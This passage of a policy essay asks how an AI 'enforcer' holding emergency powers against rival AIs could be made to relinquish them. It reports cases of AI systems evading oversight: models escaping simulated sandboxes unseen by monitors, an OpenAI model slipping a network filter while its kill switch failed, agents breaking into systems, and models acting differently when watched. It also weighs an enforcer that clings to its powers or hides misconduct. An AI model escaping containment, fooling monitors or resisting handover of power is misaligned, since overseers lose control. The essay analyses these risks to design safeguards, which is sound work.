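If *q* is 90%, as before, and *a* is 2%, the probability settles at 20%, however long the calm lasts. If *a* is 5%, it settles at 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but under these assumptions no number of quiet years could show that the danger was over.

The stakes might also make any remaining risk look too high. In the earlier model of blame, society should end an emergency when the added risk is below *S*/*H*, the yearly harm from the powers divided by the harm of an attack, which was 2% in the example. If a hostile AI could do 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 0.002%, a risk too small to measure. Scher and colleagues reason this way about superintelligence. They point out that four countries outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have acquired nuclear weapons, and argue that the world could not survive even one comparable failure with AI.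 But an enforcer that abused its powers over everyone could make *S* enormous too, so large stakes do not automatically favour keeping the powers.

### The falling cost of building a rival

Computing offers one way to estimate how many people could build a rival. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level. They used scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

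capability = *k* × log(training computation) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra computation helps and *b* the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

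At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ / 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²², after five years. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly 200 years to complete the larger training run and nine days to complete the smaller one. Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites about a 1.3-fold yearly increase in the computation a dollar buys.

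A fixed limit on computing therefore permits more capable systems every year. To keep capability constant, the enforcer would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level each year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁰ after five years, which a single H100 chip could reach in about a day and a half. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if such trends continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

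The rate is very uncertain, mainly because the Llama families gave different values of *k*. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a gain of 4, 5 or 20 times a year, depending on the family, and their full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. They got about 9 when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

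| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after five years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 years |

There is much better evidence that the computation needed for a given AI capability is falling than for how fast it is falling, and a constant rate is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, though that could reflect more computing as well as better algorithms. Earlier progress in the narrower field of image recognition was slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to reach one level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019,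 or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Even at that rate, the computation needed would fall about fifteenfold in five years.

Even when today's capabilities become cheap, a rival may still be unable to defeat the enforcer, which would be improving too. If the danger is that a rival could defeat the enforcer, a rival matters only when it comes close to the enforcer's level. But some capabilities are dangerous however advanced the enforcer is. A model that can help design a biological weapon, for example, matters as soon as enough people can build or download it.

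Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show roughly how quickly capabilities spread. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind (Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's researchers describe one case in which a restricted model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself was announced about five months before they analysed an open-weight model with similar abilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

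These gaps may understate the leaders' advantage, since companies keep some models private. The gaps suggest that an absolute danger would spread within a year of first appearing in a public model. They are more reassuring about a relative danger, because the leaders have stayed ahead.

### Treaties with no end date

Most proposals to limit advanced AI involve treaties between governments, not an AI enforcer, but a treaty also needs a rule for when its restrictions end. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It has no end date, and although a conference would review it every three years, it would continue whatever the conference concluded. Amendments would need consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an end to the restrictions.

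Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, which they think could last decades. These include years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. The conditions would give governments something to work towards, but they do not appear in the draft's articles on duration and revision, and meeting them all, along with the additional demands, would be very hard.

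The thresholds are easier to change than the treaty itself. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This emergency power therefore has a better exit rule than the treaty as a whole.

A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. The prohibition would still apply to it afterwards, and other countries could use sabotage or military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Each use of force would have to stop once the particular threat was gone, much as courts have sometimes ended an emergency measure while leaving the emergency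 in place.

Arms control treaties often have no end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention is of unlimited duration, and the parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, after an initial term of 25 years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drew on both treaties. The chemical weapons ban is not seen as a permanent emergency because it is ordinary law with a narrow purpose. Scher and colleagues' treaty would reach further into civilian life by restricting research and monitoring some scientists' employment. They admit that governments could abuse these powers but consider an uncontrolled race a greater danger to freedom, since it might give a few people control of superintelligence.

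A more limited proposal has an exit condition. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms can get around a limit on computing, but not a limit on loss. But the measure misses what models learn in the second stage, including much of their skill at writing code. The companies would also make the commitments individually, so a rival could decline.

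### An American emergency over rival technology

The United States already has a standing emergency over what rivals might develop. On 9 August 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14105 declared an emergency over advances by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses. The order restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI.

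Presidents have renewed the emergency three times through the yearly notices that the National Emergencies Act requires. Biden did so in August 2024, in a notice reprinted in the Falls Church News-Press' *Biden Issues Executive Order Dealing With Sensitive Technology Threats to National Security* (2024). Trump renewed it in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 6, 2025* (2025) and again on 3 August 2026, extending it until August 2027. All three notices describe the threat in the same terms.

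The reasons in the latest notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026), could justify renewal for as long as the two countries compete. Trump cited the other side's "comprehensive, long-term strategies" and wrote that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investment. A country can have that ability for decades without using it. A related emergency over foreign threats to the information technology supply chain began in May 2019, and the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continued it for another year.

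The comparison has limits, because Executive Order 14105 mainly affects investors and three years is not long for an American emergency. The concern about China's technology may also be entirely justified. But the emergency has no obvious end, because it was declared over another country's continuing progress.

### How the threat could end

The enforcer might gain a lead so large that no rival could close it, perhaps by using its abilities to improve itself. The public record does not yet show such a lead. Raschka found that several major open-weight models were about two to six months behind at release, from Llama 3.1 at 71 days in 2024 to Amazon's Ergo at 175 days in December 2026. Computing power is more concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to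 China. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that sevenfold advantage equals only about thirteen months of progress.

Controlling hardware could also end the threat, since training an advanced model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find fewer than 100. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 77 in four years. Hardware control would therefore last only if algorithms stopped improving, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A small group using an entirely different method might still escape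 notice.

A large lead or control of hardware would prevent rival AIs from emerging only while someone maintained it. The enforcer could truthfully report that no rival existed and still argue that one would appear if it gave up its powers.

Good defences would avoid this problem, because people could then tolerate a rival's existence. Secure software would make a hostile AI's cyberattacks less dangerous, and better vaccines and protective equipment would do the same for engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because they expect some new weapons to be cheap to use and extremely hard to stop. They also note that attackers may have an advantage at first even where defenders eventually win. Their objection is strong if superintelligence arrives suddenly, since it might invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. It is weaker if rivals trail the enforcer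 by several months, since the enforcer could use that time to find and fix the weaknesses they would exploit.

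## Whether an AI enforcer's emergency could be made to end

How long an AI enforcer kept its emergency powers would depend only partly on the threat from rival AIs. The causes that have prolonged emergencies under human governments might also apply to it, though this is an inference from the history of states and the behaviour of current AI systems.

### How the causes of permanent emergencies would carry over

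Whether an AI enforcer's emergency powers renew by default is a design choice. The people who set up the enforcer could make these powers expire unless humans voted to keep them. If they let it renew its own powers, however, the problem would be worse than in the United States. American presidents renew emergencies with a page of stock reasons, whereas an enforcer could produce a long, current and well-argued case every time with almost no effort.

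Governments would probably depend on an AI enforcer's emergency more than Israeli ministries depended on theirs. The ministries relied on emergency orders because replacing them took work. Governments under an enforcer's protection might also stop maintaining their own defences, for instance by closing the units that look for illegal AI projects. Ending the emergency after ten years could then leave them more exposed than they were before it began.

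An AI enforcer should be less likely to use emergency powers against ordinary opponents. Mubarak's government prosecuted members of the Muslim Brotherhood before elections, but an enforcer would have no party to protect. Its mandate could still lead it to act against political opponents. For example, a group that urged engineers not to cooperate with inspections would be taking part in politics, but it would also make a rival AI slightly more likely. People with authority over the enforcer might also use it against their own critics, much as France's interior ministry used anti-terrorism orders against protesters.

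An AI enforcer's emergency powers would become permanent rules more easily than a state's do. France's parliament had to write and debate a new law to move emergency powers into ordinary law. An AI enforcer would apply its ordinary rules and its emergency powers through the same system, so a method of searching computers that it adopted in a crisis could become routine without any vote.

The enforcer itself would have no career to lose and so no reason to fear blame, but its developers could accidentally train it to act as though it did. If they penalised it heavily for every attack it failed to prevent, and never for a needless search, it would learn to search too readily, as a politician afraid of blame might. The humans who voted on renewal would still fear blame, probably more than today's leaders do, because they could lose the whole framework if they made a mistake.

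The problem of evidence would be much worse with an AI enforcer. Years without a rival would be little evidence that the danger had passed, because a new one could appear at any time. The enforcer would also run the sensors, choose which projects to stop and report what it had found. If it halted a project early, nobody could find out afterwards whether the project would have produced a rival AI or was harmless research.

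### What would make the emergency harder to end

Outsiders can sometimes test a government's claim of emergency by looking at how other governments responded, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it noted that only Britain had derogated over al-Qaeda. They could not compare a single worldwide enforcer with others like it, and the enforcer might be the only party able to judge how close a rival was.

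Its overseers could try to check its reasoning instead. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to read it. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models before release, held 25 interviews with experts. Their May 2026 paper, *Loss of Oversight*, warned that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode. By December, AISI's tests showed that many of the relevant properties were weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

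A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

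The escape figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps, and the newest model tested scored 32%. Still, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reading a model's actions and reasoning as a core approach to stopping it before it does harm. If an enforcer could reason without writing anything down, its overseers could not tell from its written case for renewal whether it had other reasons for keeping its powers.

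One response is to keep AI from getting too far ahead of the people who supervise it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would conflict with an AI enforcer's need to stay ahead of its rivals, unless it could hold every rival to the same limits.

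Human emergencies also end because rulers die, tire or lose office. Egypt's ended the year after Mubarak fell, and Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove this source of change. Software does not age, and its operators can store exact copies of a system's goals, compare them for errors and restore an earlier version if the goals drift. The paper concludes that it is technically feasible for institutions built on such AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, but does not predict that anyone will build them. An enforcer maintained this way would have no successor to decide afresh whether to keep the powers.

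An AI enforcer would also need fewer people to carry out its orders. Louis Post could cancel deportation warrants in 1920 because the government needed an official to approve them. An enforcer that ran its own inspections and shut down computers remotely might never depend on an official who could refuse.

### What could make it easier to end

Designers could define the enforcer's mandate far more precisely than legislators usually define an emergency. They could specify, for example, that emergency powers require evidence of a particular project, and that the possibility of a rival is never enough. Gross's warning that nobody has managed to define an emergency in advance would still apply, since a new kind of threat might not fit the definition.

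The enforcer could also log every decision, which no interior ministry does. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that logs help only if the AI cannot tamper with them. Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. An enforcer able to defeat every other AI would presumably be much better at hiding its misconduct, so humans would have to keep the logs on systems it could not reach.

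Most importantly, developers could try to build an enforcer that gives up its powers when told to. Two companies have published rules that bear on this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone seize illegitimate and near-total control of society. Claude may find an argument for crossing one of these limits interesting, but it should still refuse, even if the argument seems compelling or is its own. The limits restrict Claude's own conduct and do not require it to prevent other people from doing the same things.

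Both features would suit an AI enforcer, though this is an inference and not something Anthropic proposes. An enforcer that wanted to stay in power could always argue persuasively that a rival might be about to appear. A fixed rule against holding emergency powers without human renewal would apply however good that argument was. The enforcer could also always obey the rule by stopping, whereas a duty to protect the framework whatever the consequences would give it a reason to resist. The drawback is that the enforcer would also stop when a rival really was about to appear.

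Microsoft has gone further, with a draft code from September that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had already announced that the company wanted superintelligence to be subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. The draft code also requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An enforcer under this code would have to let the framework fail if the only alternative was to keep powers that humans had withdrawn.

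These documents state what developers want, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 gives reason for caution. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents involving systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For example, OpenAI agents spent several days breaking into computers belonging to the AI hosting platform Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself.

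Developers could rehearse a handover of power, but the results would be hard to trust. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Even if the enforcer could not tell a drill from the real thing, a hundred successful handovers would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, because an enforcer with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all hundred (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An enforcer that always yields to humans could still be manipulated through them, because a rival AI, or the people behind it, could try to deceive or threaten whoever had the authority to end the emergency.

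### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In one small real case, an emergency measure ended and left rules behind. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap it found in network filtering. The headline adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused the training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again.

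OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but the new restrictions stayed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had barred internet access. By November, OpenAI had one system that automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and another that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

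This is a mild case of normalization, and probably a welcome one, because the lasting rules restrict the company that wrote them. The pause was much easier to end than an enforcer's emergency would be. Every day without training set OpenAI back in a competitive industry, so it had a strong reason to finish quickly, whereas an enforcer's emergency would mostly burden other people. OpenAI also chose the test for ending the pause, which was its own confidence, and outsiders could not check that.

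AISI set a better test for itself after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It stopped its riskiest evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed the tests. It had made the changes by 1 October and resumed most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An organisation can complete a list of tasks like this one, but it could never meet a condition that required rival AIs to become impossible.

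### Exit rules for an AI enforcer

A separate body could decide whether the threat still justified an AI enforcer's emergency powers without being able to use those powers itself, much as a Roman consul named someone else as dictator. That body would need a standard of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of certain advanced training runs before continuing them, ideally with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. The enforcer could be required to make a similar case for each renewal, naming the rival project, the evidence for it and the findings that would prove the claim wrong.

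The difficulty is how capable to make the certifier. A certifier that could check the enforcer's evidence independently would have to be almost as capable as the enforcer, and an AI that capable might itself be a rival. A weaker certifier would avoid this danger but would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

Several certifiers would help only if they made different mistakes. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a live threat has gone, and that the powers lapse if at least two of three reach that conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful lapse is

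3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If all three run on copies of one model and make the same errors, the chance is still 5%.

The powers could lapse unless humans voted to renew them, whatever the certifier found. OpenAI already uses a similar default in training. Under procedures from August 2026, staff must pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Stopping is harder in practice. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

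The enforcer's powers would therefore have to lapse technically as well as legally. Its access to networks, inspection systems and weapons could depend on codes that expire unless officials reissue them. This would fail if the enforcer found a way around the codes, as OpenAI's model found a way around the filter. It could also fail if officials approved every renewal request, as El Salvador's legislators have done each month.

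Another rule would adapt Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, by also reducing the enforcer's powers each time. In its first month, the enforcer might be allowed to shut down data centres and search buildings without a warrant. After one renewal it would need a judge's approval for searches, and after two it could only monitor large groups of chips. Removing one power at a time would also provide evidence of what each had contributed, which a government could otherwise get only by ending the emergency altogether.

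Humans, rather than the enforcer, should choose which of its powers are removed first. When Mubarak's government gave up several powers in 2010, it kept arrest and detention, the ones it used most. Narrowing the enforcer's powers also assumes that the danger is shrinking. If the cost of building a rival keeps falling, the enforcer would lose powers while the number of possible rivals grew.

Another approach is to handle the lasting part of the threat through ordinary law, as Greene recommends for states. Permanent rules could require licences for large computing clusters and allow inspections with a warrant, with appeals to a court. Emergency powers would then apply only to a named project and end once inspectors confirmed it was disabled. The permanent rules would need limits on their use, because France's experience suggests that officials will find new targets for a permanent power.

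Emergencies over particular projects might also run together. If such projects arise at random, *λ* of them a year, and each emergency lasts *d* years, the share of time with at least one emergency in force is

1 − e^(−*λd*).

If each emergency lasted three months, two projects a year would put the world under emergency powers about 39% of the time, and twelve projects a year would do so about 95% of the time. At that rate, the rule would produce a nearly permanent emergency, though each individual emergency would at least concern a real project that others could examine.

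### When a wrongful lapse cannot be undone

Any of these rules could end an emergency by mistake. States can usually correct that, as seven American governors did when they reinstated their Covid-19 emergencies. But if a rival AI grew strong enough during a lapse to defeat the enforcer, nobody could reinstate the emergency.

In human emergencies, short terms mostly protect liberty at little risk, but each extra vote to renew an AI enforcer's powers would add to the danger. Suppose a decisive threat is live throughout a five-year period, and each review has a 1% chance of wrongly ending the powers. The probability of at least one wrongful lapse would be about 5% with yearly reviews and about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) with monthly ones.

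Designers could reduce the risk by making a lapse gradual. The enforcer might immediately lose its power to use force but keep watching for rivals for six more months. Humans could also keep the means to restore its powers quickly. But the builders of a rival could wait for a known end date before acting, and an enforcer that could regain its powers within minutes would still have most of the capability that made people want a limit.

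The risk of letting an AI enforcer's emergency powers lapse depends largely on how far behind its rivals are. If the nearest rival were several months behind, a mistaken lapse of a few weeks would probably be recoverable. If a rival could catch up within days by improving itself, even a short lapse might be irreversible. The enforcer would know best which situation applied, but it would also have the most to lose from a lapse.

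### For and against a permanent emergency

Someone who accepts a permanent emergency could argue that people living under excessive powers can still reform them later, but could not recover from a hostile AI that had taken control. On this view, if the threat never ends, any date for giving up the powers is arbitrary, and every renewal adds a chance of a fatal error. They could also argue that an AI enforcer with no party or career would be a safer holder of lasting powers than any president, and that making the powers permanent and limiting them carefully would be more honest than holding a yearly vote whose result everyone already knows.

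Opponents can answer that keeping the powers may be just as irreversible. The enforcer might have subtly wrong goals, or a small group might gain control of it, and the same powers that stopped rivals would stop anyone from correcting the mistake. Suppose a rival would have a 1% chance each year of destroying the framework if the enforcer had no emergency powers. Suppose also that the powers would remove this risk but add a 0.1% yearly chance of an equally permanent disaster caused by the enforcer. Over a century, the risk would be about 63% without the powers and 10% with them, so people should keep the powers. If the yearly figures were reversed, people should give the powers up. Nobody can estimate either figure well, and most of the evidence about rivals would come from the enforcer.

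The argument for permanence would also justify the powers as strongly in the five-hundredth year as in the first. It would justify wider powers too, since someone could always imagine a rival that the enforcer would miss with its existing ones.

The case against a permanent emergency seems stronger, because a lasting threat requires lasting powers but not lasting exemption from safeguards. Ordinary law can provide for permanent inspections and licensing, subject to warrants and appeals. A fast-moving rival might require the enforcer to act before anyone could approve it, but humans could still review the action within hours and reverse it. This answer fails if the safeguards would let a rival escape the enforcer, for example if a court hearing would reveal how the enforcer finds hidden projects. People would then have to choose between the risk from rivals and the risk from the enforcer,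 with poor evidence about both.
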